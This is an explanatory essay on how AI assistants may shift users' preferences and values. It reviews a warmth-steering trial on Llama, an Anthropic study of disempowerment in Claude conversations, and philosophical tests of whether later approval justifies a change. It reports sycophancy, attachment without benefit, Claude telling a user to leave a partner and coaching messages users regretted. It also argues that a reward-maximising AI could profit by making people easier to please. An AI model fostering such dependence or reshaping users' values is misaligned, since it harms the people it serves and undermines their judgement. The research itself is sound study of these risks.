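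A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained an extra list, called a steering vector, that pushes the model's replies from cold and formal towards warm ones that seek a relationship. Adding the vector while the model wrote made it friendlier and subtracting it made it colder, with a multiplier between −1 and +1 setting the strength.

In the main trial, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 people to talk to one of five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either their emotional life or British policy, with an AI that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

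At the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Boredom alone does not explain the change, because ratings of the friendly versions fell by about 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by about 0.19. People never found the friendly versions noticeably more helpful.

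Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, a measure called separation distress. Over the month, it averaged 6 points higher with the friendly versions. It rose in every condition, by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster the friendlier the AI was. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the AI.

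Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Some of that distress may have been regret at the end of a pleasant, paid routine. Because everyone shared that routine, the difference in distress between the friendly and cold versions is better evidence of attachment than the overall rise.

The clearest sign of a changed preference was that, after a month with a friendly version of an AI, people rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used a cold one, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Discussing emotional topics added 7.5 points compared with discussing policy. Among people who had only one session, neither difference was detectable a month later. Repetition seems to matter, but most persuasion experiments don't include repeated sessions.

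Averages hide a good deal of variety. Kirk and colleagues sorted people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month:

| Pattern over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Wanted it more, liked it less | 23.0% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |

The 23% figure is easy to over-read because everyone falls into one of the four rows, and random variation in the answers would put some people in each. Comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern of wanting more and liking less. When people used a friendly version and also discussed their emotions, which is closer to how AI companions work in practice, the figure was one in 11.

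A behavioural test gave a less clear result. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. They said goodbye most often to the moderately friendly version, but many also said goodbye to the coldest one, and overall the friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly.

None of this detectably improved psychosocial health. After a month, users of the friendly and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on combined measures of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and by 0.04 on loneliness and social connection, which was not significant. The margins of error were narrow enough to make a large average benefit or harm unlikely. People who had discussed their emotions had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The friendly versions lifted people's mood just after a conversation,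 but this effect also wore off over the weeks.

This is suggestive evidence for the theory that a system can gain by changing its users. The behaviour wins high ratings in the first session and leaves people wanting more of it, without measurably benefiting them. It is also close to how real products behave. When the researchers placed 100 models on the same scale, the typical 2025 release scored about 0.28, not far from the 0.5 at which engagement and attachment peaked. However, the researchers chose this behaviour, whereas the theory requires the system to find it through training.

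It is also uncertain whether warmth itself caused the attachment. On a standard test, the steered model's sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting the team tried to 89% at the warmest, though the trials used a slightly narrower range. Participants may therefore have become attached partly to being agreed with. "Wanting" here means moderate answers on a questionnaire from a general sample of adults. Kirk and colleagues think heavy use that crowds out healthier activities is a better comparison than severe addiction.

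### Signs of influence in everyday conversations

In most of these experiments, researchers set up the AI to influence people. To see what happens when they don't, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team had language models grade and summarise the conversations.

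In research summarised by Anthropic, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Anthropic illustrates all three with someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other work, or lead them to put title and pay above the creative fulfilment they actually care about. It might also draft a cover letter that leaves out what really drives them, which they then send.

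The graders looked for the potential for each of these and rated it as mild, moderate or severe. The approximate rates were:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

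In a typical severe case involving value judgements, a user in a troubled relationship repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong. Claude called the partner toxic or manipulative and told the user to leave, without asking what the user wanted from love or commitment. The user mostly accepted this. In nearly all such conversations, the user had asked for Claude's judgement.

These rates measure the potential for disempowerment, not how many people Claude harmed. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about their illness, so the potential for disempowerment is always there, but a good doctor uses that position in the patient's interest. Similarly, someone who asks Claude whether a friend treated them badly may get an answer that fits their own values. The grading scale for value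 judgements mostly measures how far the user leaves the judgement to Claude, and a single transcript rarely shows what the user's values were to begin with.

The measurements are rough too. The main grader was itself a Claude model, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but one level separates mild from moderate, and the rates for those two levels differ by a factor of two to four.

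### Approval and regret

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of all three types, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Their share of this sample also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not determine why. Companies have used ratings like these in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so users' approval could influence how models behave. But ratings are only part of the training signal. The team tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer, and found that it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

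In 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, the graders found signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had acted against their own values.

The second kind includes the clearest cases of regret. In a cluster of about 50, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Rated conversations with signs of this kind got fewer thumbs-up than average, but this is almost true by definition, because expressing regret was one of the signs.

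People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them and kept rating their conversations highly, even though some had by then ended relationships or lost money. Their ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether they were better off.

The graders found no case in the 1.5 million conversations in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. Sharma and colleagues warn against taking this as good news, because their method works only if the user recognises the harm and mentions it in the same conversation. The person who wrote "it wasn't me" could judge the message because they still held the values it went against. Someone whose values had really shifted would be content, like Alice with her fast food, and a search for regret would miss them. The method can therefore hardly ever detect influence that has changed a person's values.

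### What nobody asked the participants

None of these experiments followed people for more than about two weeks after a chatbot tried to persuade them. Kirk and colleagues report results for daily users only up to the final session, so it is unknown whether their greater wish for AI companionship lasted beyond the month. Neither they nor Teng and colleagues used a general values questionnaire, such as the one used to track Dutch adults over twelve years. A person might rate a nepotistic manager more leniently, or look forward more to a chat with an AI, and still rank security, achievement and kindness as before.

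A larger gap is that none of these studies asked the same person, both before and after a lasting change, whether the change was a good one. The month-long trial came closest. Participants rated their interest in AI companionship at the start and end, and said whether they thought it had changed. The reported measures do not include whether they would have welcomed such a change beforehand or were glad of it afterwards. Although 93% said they had enjoyed the study, that does not show whether they approved of its effect on what they wanted. The Claude users who expressed regret did so only afterwards, and about a message they had sent rather than a change in their values. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither, but they did not put this question to the people whose answers had changed.

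Such a study would not be hard to design. Before the first conversation, researchers could describe a possible result, such as a stronger wish for AI company with no improvement in loneliness, and ask participants whether they would want it. They could ask again at the end of the month and six months after that, and do the same with a group that used a cold version. The early question might make people wary and weaken the effect, so some participants would have to skip it. Without those answers, a rise of 5.8 points could mean that people had found a comfort they were glad of, or that they had acquired a want they would rather not have.

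## Whether the earlier or the later self should judge a change

If researchers asked people about a change in their values both before and after it happened, the two answers might conflict, and someone would have to decide which to follow. The best-known rule for such decisions comes from public policy and favours the later answer. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed it for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to pick one option without taking away the others, such as putting healthy food at the top of a cafeteria menu. Under their "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is acceptable if the people affected would judge themselves better off for it afterwards.

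*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes a hypothetical test: whether the person, after the nudge, would be glad to have been nudged if they had all the relevant evidence, had unlimited time to think and made no errors of reasoning. Nobody has to actually ask them. Being glad of the choice is not enough, because some people would rather make their own mistakes. They might be pleased to have eaten the salad but resent having been nudged to order it.

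The test works best for people who already want a long and healthy life but give in to cake. It is harder to apply when it is unclear whether the person is making a mistake. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension and would pay £200 only with a nudge, because they care much less about their old age than about the present. If this is an error of reasoning, the imagined version of them no longer makes it and probably approves of the nudge. If it is a reasonable attitude, the imagined version may not approve. Pettigrew thinks the person's own view of what is rational should nearly always decide.

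### Approval that the change itself produced

A more serious problem arises when an intervention changes what the person values. In a version he calls Happy Parent, Pettigrew returns to the person who prefers to stay childless but would come to prefer being a parent if they adopted. Suppose the government nudges this person into adopting. Afterwards they are glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. Yet the government has steered them towards a life they did not want, and has relied on their living that life to change their preference.

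L. A. Paul, who coined the term "transformative experience", and Sunstein himself raised this objection together. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), they conclude that the test gives no definite answer for choices like this, since people might be happy either way. Someone the government nudged to stay childless would keep their present values and could approve of that nudge too. Paul and Sunstein think some measure of welfare might break the tie, though they see serious difficulties in comparing such different lives.

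The contented Alice approves of the assistant that soothed her, so its influence may also pass the test. The imagined corrections offer her some protection, because the corrected Alice would know what her diet was doing to her and how the developers had trained the assistant. But if the assistant has changed how much she minds being unhealthy, she could learn all this and still be content.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman criticised the same way of thinking when people apply it to their own choices. "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason to do something, even though it sounds like a good reason to go for a run. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) adapts one of her examples. Deborah wants a baby and can try to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus, and a child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting would avoid this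 risk. But if she conceives now, she will love that child and will prefer having had them to having had any other, including the healthy child she would have had by waiting. She will be glad she conceived now, but that is plainly a bad reason not to wait.

Deborah isn't mistaken in her later judgement, because waiting would have produced a different child and she loves this one. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* makes the related point that many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they had, and that their higher-order preferences may change along with their other preferences. Later approval can therefore be sincere and well informed but still be a poor guide to what the person should have done.

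According to Pettigrew, this kind of reasoning ignores what the person wants now and makes the wrong comparison about the future. He illustrates the second fault with a laboratory cafeteria that serves pills as starters. On the sorbet menu, the pill makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and dessert is the sorbet. On the ice cream menu, the pill makes the diner hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and dessert is the ice cream. A diner who picks the ice cream menu will be glad not to have got sorbet, while one who picks the sorbet menu will wish they had ice cream. The sorbet menu is still obviously better, because that diner gets a dessert they love.

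Users' approval of an AI has the same limitation. It shows how the changed person ranks what happened against what might have happened, but not how content they would have been, by the standards they would have had, if the AI had left them alone.

### Asking both before and after

An obvious fix is to require both the earlier and the later self to approve the change. This rules out the nudge in Happy Parent, because the person objects beforehand. It also rules out Deborah's choice to conceive now and the soothing of Alice, who would have been horrified at the start.

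Pettigrew argues that the repair fails in another case, Unhappy Parent. Here the person slightly prefers parenthood from the outset and would go on preferring it whatever they did. But becoming a parent would make them value their life far less. He gives these scores:

| When the person judges | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
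| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

Parenthood gets the higher score in every row, so a nudge to adopt passes the repaired test. But someone who adopts ends up scoring their life at 12, while someone who stays childless scores theirs at 120, with slight regret. The repaired test misses this loss because it only checks which option the person prefers at each time, and the loss appears only when comparing scores from different times.

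### The case for the earlier self

Another response is to give the earlier self the final word. The best-known argument for this is a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Pettigrew retells. A young Russian count in the nineteenth century is a socialist who will inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife can cancel the document, and because he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to do so. Years later, he asks her to cancel it.

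Parfit thinks she should refuse, even though someone who has received a promise can normally release the other person from it. He argues that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, no longer the person to whom she made the promise. On this view, the older man cannot release her from it, just as a man cannot release his father from a promise made to his mother.

If the older man is in effect someone else, it is also unclear why the younger one may give away land that the older one would have owned. Readers may also side with the young count because they prefer his ideals, as well as because he is the earlier self. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, separates these two reasons by reversing a similar case. Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows he will later want to spend it on portraits of himself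 and his pets. Most people would probably tell him to commit. Fernanda wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity when she retires. If the earlier self should decide, she should commit the money to portraits, but Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later, morally better values.

Old wishes can also look irrelevant once a person has abandoned them. The philosopher Richard Hare wanted to drive trains when he was a small boy. He imagined being offered the chance at eighteen, when he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, and asked whether the old ambition should count. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to base a decision partly on what they wanted ten years ago. A rule that always favoured the earlier self could also bind people indefinitely. Pettigrew notes that if people had to stick to whatever plan they once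 thought best, anyone who had planned their whole life could never rationally act on a new preference. An assistant that followed such a rule would hold its users to the tastes they had when they signed up.

But Pettigrew thinks Brandt goes too far. He imagines a young woman, Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni is undecided, and it seems reasonable for her to let that hope settle the choice. Past selves make sacrifices too, as when someone saves money or studies for years, and Pettigrew argues that a person may give their past selves' wishes some weight for the same reason. This argument does not go as far as letting past selves veto a change.

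### Judging each life by the person who leads it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers a person who will want to be single if they marry and will want to be married if they stay single. Whatever they choose, they will prefer the alternative. Bykvist argues that only how someone feels about a life while leading it counts, so the person should compare how they would feel about being married if they married with how they would feel about being single if they stayed single.

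This view gives the right result in Unhappy Parent, where the parent scores their own life at 12 and the childless person scores theirs at 120. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, shows that the view conflicts with the idea that a life is better for someone if they would prefer it whichever life they led. In his example, a person leading the first life scores it at 0 and the second at −2. If they led the second life, they would score the first at 8 and the second at 6. They prefer the first life either way, but they would be indifferent to the first while leading it and pleased with the second while leading that. Bykvist concludes that preferences between two lives do not determine which is better.

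Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, extends the approach to changes within one life, judging each period by the attitudes the person has during it. Suppose a young adventurer scores youth at 4 and a quiet old age at 1, and the same person in old age scores youth at 1 and old age at 2. Youth counts as the better period, because it scored 4 at the time and old age scored only 2. This answer does not depend on when someone asks. The view also does not require people to judge periods they can't understand. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) describes how some experiences let people imagine possibilities they could not imagine before, and on Bykvist's view a person who has not yet had such an experience need not assess life after it.

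A drawback of Bykvist's view is that the earlier self's objections to a later period do not count at all. Alice's horror at what she would become does not affect how well her contented years go. Some theories do count such attitudes. *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* compares them with Bykvist's view through the example of a person who scores youth at 10 when young and −3 when old, and old age at −5 when young and 7 when old. Adding the scores from both times gives youth 7 and old age 2, whereas on Bykvist's view they stay at 10 and 7. Youth scores higher either way, but when the scores are added, the young person's dislike of old age lowers its total by five points. For Alice, such a deduction could determine whether the change counts as better for her.

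Bykvist's rule for periods also closely resembles real-time reward, so an AI that pursued it could gain by making people easier to please. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person would always rather the AI did nothing, but gives everything higher scores once influenced. This has the same pattern as Unhappy Parent. In both cases, the earlier and later selves prefer the same option, but the scores people give their lives as they live them favour the other. Many people will want to follow those scores in the parenthood case and the selves' shared preference in the AI case, but the difference can't be justified from the numbers alone.

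Bykvist has two defences. His theory is about what is good for a person, and an AI may be wrong to bring about something even if it is good for them. He also assumes that all the attitudes in his examples are equally autonomous, rational and informed, which Alice's contentment may not be. But deciding whether it is autonomous requires knowing how she came to have it, which the scores do not show.

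### An average of selves

Pettigrew tries to give every self a say. He compares a person to a company with a succession of chief executives, in which the present self currently holds the job and decides on behalf of all the past and future selves. To score an outcome, the present self takes a weighted average of the scores that each self existing in that outcome would give it. Like Bykvist, Pettigrew counts how much the future parent would value parenthood, but not what they would think of a childless life. He also counts what the present self thinks of becoming a parent, which Bykvist does not.

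A small invented example leaves out past selves. The present self scores parenthood at 4 and childlessness at 10. The future parent would score parenthood at 12, and the future childless person would score childlessness at 10. If w is the weight on the present self, between 0 and 1, and the future self gets the rest, then:

parenthood = 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w

childlessness = 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10

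Parenthood scores higher when 12 − 8w is greater than 10, which means w is below 0.25. For that, the present self would have to give the future parent more than three times the weight it gives itself.

Suppose an outside party, such as an AI that the new parent will consult every day, can raise the future parent's score from 12 to 30. Parenthood then scores 30 − 26w and ranks higher whenever w is below about 0.77.

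| Weight on the present self (w) | Childlessness | Parenthood if the parent scores it at 12 | Parenthood if the parent scores it at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 10.4 | 24.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.0 | 17.0 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 5.6 | 9.2 |

Someone who gives their present self three-quarters of the weight would stay childless in the original example but adopt in the new one, although their present score for parenthood is still 4. Giving the present self more weight only raises the score the future parent must give parenthood for it to be chosen. If that score is F and the present self's weight is w, parenthood is chosen when w is below (F − 10)/(F − 4), which approaches 1 as F grows. Even when w is 0.9, any F above 64 is enough. A high enough F can therefore outweigh the present self unless w is 1, in which case the earlier self alone decides.

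The average doesn't show why the score rose. An AI might raise it by finding the parent childcare and friends, which would improve the parent's life, or by making the parent easier to please while leaving that life as it was, as Alice's assistant did. An AI that used this average to decide how to treat people would have a reason to create later selves with very high scores, much like an AI that maximised real-time reward.

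### Whether extreme later selves should count for less

Pettigrew sees a similar danger in giving every self equal weight, and calls it the Stoic objection. Suppose an activist can either make an oppressive society somewhat better, or give up and learn to approve of it as it is. Their past, present and future selves would all score the improved society at 4. The past and present selves score the oppressive one at 2, but a future self who had learned to approve of it would score it at 9. With equal weights, the average is 4 for improving society and about 4.3 for giving up. Pettigrew finds it intolerable that someone should come to prefer oppression when they could have reduced it.

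Pettigrew offers two safeguards. The first is to give no weight to a self whose values are morally abhorrent, though this would not help Alice, since being content with a burger is not abhorrent. The second is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from the present self's. This fits Parfit's view of the Russian count, whose older self had become a stranger to him. It also means that a future self gets less weight as its scores become more extreme. In Fernando's case, Pettigrew expects the lower weight to offset the more extreme scores, so that Fernando still gives to charity however much his later self wants the money.

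Whether they balance depends on how fast the weight falls. In the parenthood example, suppose the two selves start with equal weights, so that childlessness wins by 10 to 8. When the future parent's score rises to 30, the weight on that self must drop from 0.5 to below about 0.23 for childlessness to still win. If it drops only to 0.3, parenthood wins by 11.8 to 10, which is the result the outside party wanted.

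A slow change could bypass this safeguard. The young count compares himself with an old man whose values are very different from his own, but someone who talks to an assistant every day might compare themselves only with the person they will be next week. That person's values are nearly the same, so they get almost full weight. Each week the person could accept another small change, and after some years they could hold values to which their original self would have given hardly any weight.

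### Comparing scores, setting weights and choosing authentically

All these sums assume that a 12 from one self represents a stronger desire than a 10 from another. Pettigrew measures how strongly someone wants an outcome by the risks they would take to get it. If a person is indifferent between a certain outcome and a coin toss between the best and worst things they can imagine, that outcome is halfway up their scale. This gives each self a scale, but it does not show that two selves use the same one. Setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1 does not work either, because a man who imagined a worse outcome than before would raise his score for a lemon ice cream without wanting it any more.

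Pettigrew solves this by matching differences in how much a person values things. Someone who has joined the police, for example, might judge that her liking for the job has grown by exactly as much as she used to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Two suitable matches like this put her old and new scores on one scale. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people because they only need to compare differences, not sense the absolute strength of a desire.

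Pettigrew's account requires the later self to remember how strongly the earlier one felt, and the person making the choice to predict the result. Memory may be least reliable when an AI caused the change. For example, people who wrote with biased autocomplete suggestions tended not to notice that their views had moved. But the account has one advantage over user ratings. For Pettigrew, the strength of a desire also shows in how much the person hopes for something and how disappointed they are to lose it, so an AI that only got people to click on higher numbers would not have strengthened their desires.

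Even with a common scale, somebody has to choose the weights. Pettigrew thinks rationality requires very little here, though he recognises some obligations closer to moral ones, such as giving extra weight to past selves who made sacrifices and to future selves whom the decision will affect most. Beyond these, a person may favour the present self, much as people may favour their families over strangers. He responds to the complaint that this leaves the answer open by saying that philosophy can still suggest what to consider. Burri accepts this but thinks it limits the theory's practical use, since almost any decision about Fernando's pension is compatible with some set of weights. She adds that no work in decision theory can ultimately do much better. That freedom is tolerable when people choose for themselves, but more worrying when an AI or its developer picks the weights, because they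 could choose ones that justify whatever they already wanted to do.

Paul's objection is about authenticity. People who have never been parents cannot imagine how much they would value being one, so they have to rely on what parents report. Pettigrew gives an example in which 10% of parents score the experience at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12, for an average of −0.8. Paul argues that someone who decides by such figures leaves out their own perspective and becomes alienated from the choice. Pettigrew replies that this person uses the figures only as evidence about what their own values would be. Copying the majority's moral opinions is different, because those opinions would not tell the person what they themselves think is right.

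The reply is convincing for parenthood, where the reports come from people with many different lives and no common interest in recruiting others. Reports from an AI product's satisfied users are weaker evidence. They may correctly indicate that a new user will be satisfied too, but if the product makes people easier to please, the reports result from the influence the new user is trying to assess.

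### Pettigrew's replacement test for nudges

Pettigrew uses the weighted average to repair Thaler and Sunstein's test. He still requires the person to favour the nudge both before and after it, but each time they must judge by their average across selves, not just by their values at that moment. In the figures below, the judging self has three-quarters of the weight. The figures for before adopting are Pettigrew's, and those for afterwards follow from the same scores.

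| Case | Before adopting: parenthood against childlessness | After adopting: parenthood against childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | 38 against 12 | 98 against 12 |
| Unhappy Parent | 99 against 120 | 41 against 120 |

The nudge in Unhappy Parent now fails, as Pettigrew intended. But the nudge in Happy Parent passes, even though that case made the original test look wrong. Pettigrew accepts this result. It passes because he gives the future parent a score of 128, compared with the present self's 8 for parenthood and 12 for childlessness. With these weights, any later score above 24 lets the nudge pass before adoption. A government or company that could push the score past 24 could therefore make its own nudge legitimate.

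Many people have never decided how much their future selves should count. Pettigrew considers one such person, who would favour staying childless if they thought about it, and concludes that the government may not nudge them to adopt. He doubts that autonomy explains why. On a common view, people are autonomous if they endorse their values after reflecting on how they got them, and someone who became a parent because of the nudge would do so. He objects instead to a government shaping its citizens' ends, for example by spreading party propaganda in schools, and suggests that the objection may extend to any actor with great power over a person's life. A company whose assistant advises millions of people every day could be such an actor.

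Pettigrew would allow the nudge if there were strong evidence that the person, given the chance, would set their weights in a way that favoured it both before and after being nudged. He suggests looking at what they and others have said and chosen, but admits that such evidence is hard to get. An AI company may have years of a user's conversations, but the more its assistant has influenced that user, the less those conversations show about how the user would have set the weights without that influence.

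## What a person would endorse on reflection

Pettigrew's test averages over a person's selves as they are, even if mistakes or outside influences shaped them. Another approach is to consider what the person would endorse after careful thought. The simplest version relies on the preferences people already have about their own preferences.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but also wants to stay off it. Unlike someone torn between soup and salad, the addict wants one of his conflicting desires, the desire to abstain, to win. Frankfurt holds that when the addict takes the drug anyway, the craving has moved him against his own will. Frankfurt contrasts him with a willing addict, who is just as dependent but is glad to have the craving.

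Alice similarly sided with one of her desires over another when she told her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If higher-order preferences take priority, the assistant should follow that instruction. This works well for temptation, since someone can crave a burger and at the same time wish they didn't.

The test works less well when a person's higher-order preferences change too. Pettigrew points out that they often change together with first-order ones. The person considering adoption now prefers to be someone who puts friends and the evening club first, but after adopting would prefer to be someone who puts a child first. Asking which preferences they would rather have gives one answer before the change and another after it. Similarly, an assistant could soothe Frankfurt's unwilling addict until he no longer minded his craving. He would then be a willing addict,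 with no inner conflict for the test to detect.

Pettigrew describes a related dilemma for theories on which people are autonomous if they endorse their own preferences. If they must endorse their preferences while they have them, a willing addict can count as autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If they must have endorsed them earlier, a devoted adoptive parent may not count, because before adopting they did not endorse caring so much about a child.

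It is also unclear why higher-order preferences should have more authority. Pettigrew asks why people should bring their first-order preferences into line with their second-order ones rather than the reverse. A man who was taught as a boy that grief is weakness may wish he didn't want to mourn his brother, but his desire to mourn seems the better guide.

One could answer that Alice's instruction deserves weight because she gave it calmly, knowing what her cravings are like and what they lead to. That seems right, but then its weight comes from her knowledge and state of mind, and a first-order preference formed under the same conditions would deserve as much weight.

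### The fully informed self

Full-information theories hold that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol, and he wouldn't want it if he knew.

The procedure starts with the actual person, including their temperament and everything they care about. It then adds knowledge of the facts and of what it would be like to live each possible life, and removes errors of reasoning. The result is what this improved self would want the actual self to want.

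Richard Brandt, who doubted that old wishes should guide present choices, developed a version without the last step. He called it cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, without any persuasion or reward, and the desires that survive count as rational. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt as saying that a desire is irrational only to the extent that this exercise "would actually diminish it". The book objects that this test is still hypothetical, since it depends on what would happen in an exercise nobody has carried out. That goes a little far, because there can be good or bad evidence for a prediction about an untried exercise. A bigger problem is that a desire may survive only because it is hard to change. An addict, for example, can know all the relevant facts about a drug and crave it as much as ever.

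The philosopher Peter Railton added the last step in 1986. He identified a person's good with what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. A fully informed addict might still feel the craving but want his actual self to be free of it. The extra step also allows for differences between what the informed self and the actual self need. Alice may have good reason to get a blood test. Her fully informed self already knows the result and doesn't need the test, but would want the actual Alice to have it.

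Like Thaler and Sunstein's test, this theory can correct Alice's contentment if it comes from ignorance, but perhaps not if soothing her has changed how much she minds being ill. In that case, the earlier and later Alice might disagree even if both were informed.

The philosopher David Sobel raised this problem of "too many voices" in 1994. A person has a different improved self for each time in their life, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Picking one looks arbitrary, and averaging them brings back the problem of how to weight them. The claim that they would all agree needs an argument.

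Sobel also doubted that anyone could acquire the knowledge the theory requires. Some lives may be impossible to judge without living them, and living one can make a person unable to judge another fairly. The best arrangement he could find was for the improved self to live every life in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and to recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a quiet village life after a hundred others is very different from having known only the village, and the process might drive the person mad.

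Even a sane improved self might give bad advice. Sobel suggested that it could see the actual person's life as a healthy person might see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. An improved self with only the knowledge and skills the person could realistically acquire would be less likely to think this, but it would also know less about unfamiliar lives.

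Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that it is hard to fit all this knowledge into a single point of view. Someone who has been both a monk and a bond trader still has to compare the two lives with one set of sensitivities, and that set may favour one of them. Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988) that the same facts can be represented in different ways, with different effects on what a person wants. An instruction to give someone all the facts is therefore incomplete unless it also says how to represent them. For example, a table of survival rates and a film of a patient's last week may convey the same risk, but the film will probably change more people's diets.

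### How the order of learning can change the verdict

The instruction also doesn't specify the order in which the person learns things. Suppose Alice wants to find out how much she should value her health compared with an easy life. She plans to spend one month visiting patients who have the illness her diet may cause, and another eating whatever she likes without worrying.

Suppose her attitude starts at 0, with positive numbers for putting health first and negative numbers for putting ease first. Each month moves her 4 points in its direction if she begins it neutral or already leaning that way, but only 1 point if she begins it leaning the other way. The shift is smaller in that case because a carefree month seems reckless to her after the hospital visits, and the visits seem morbid after a carefree month.

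| Order | Start | After one month | After two months | What she endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits, then carefree month | 0 | +4 | +3 | Putting health first |
| Carefree month, then hospital visits | 0 | −4 | −3 | Putting ease first |

Both versions of Alice have had the same experiences and learned the same facts, and neither has made a reasoning error. Each could also dismiss the other's view as the result of a bad start. More reflection of the same kind moves the two verdicts further apart. If she repeats both months in the same order, she ends at +6 or −6. The average of the two verdicts is 0, or indifference, which neither version endorses.

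The numbers are invented, but they show why adding information may not produce a single answer. An ideal reasoner avoids this problem with beliefs about facts, because the rules of probability give the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in. There is no comparable rule for how much an experience should change what someone cares about. Nobody knows how often real people would reach different answers depending on the order of their experiences. Researchers could study this by giving many people the same experiences in a random order, although they could never test both orders on the same person from the same starting point.

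### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what people should have an extremely powerful AI do, and answered by applying the idea of an improved self to all of humanity. He was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes it is there. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. To extrapolate a volition is to work out what someone would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should do this for everyone alive and act where the results agree. He called his definition poetic and explained it clause by clause:

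| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | People have the facts right, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was |
| "thought faster" | They have had more time to think, or have thought better, and may have found a simpler way to get what they want |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | They have changed the parts of themselves that they would like to change |
| "had grown up farther together" | They have developed in one another's company, not each alone in a padded cell |
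| "converges rather than diverges" | Where humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI keeps the options open |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Strength counts as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10% can offset a weak, confused one of 60% |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | The AI counts only those desires that people would want it to count |
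| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want |

The first two clauses resemble a full-information theory, and the third relies on higher-order preferences. Yudkowsky illustrates the third with Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred justifies this by saying that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. He also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

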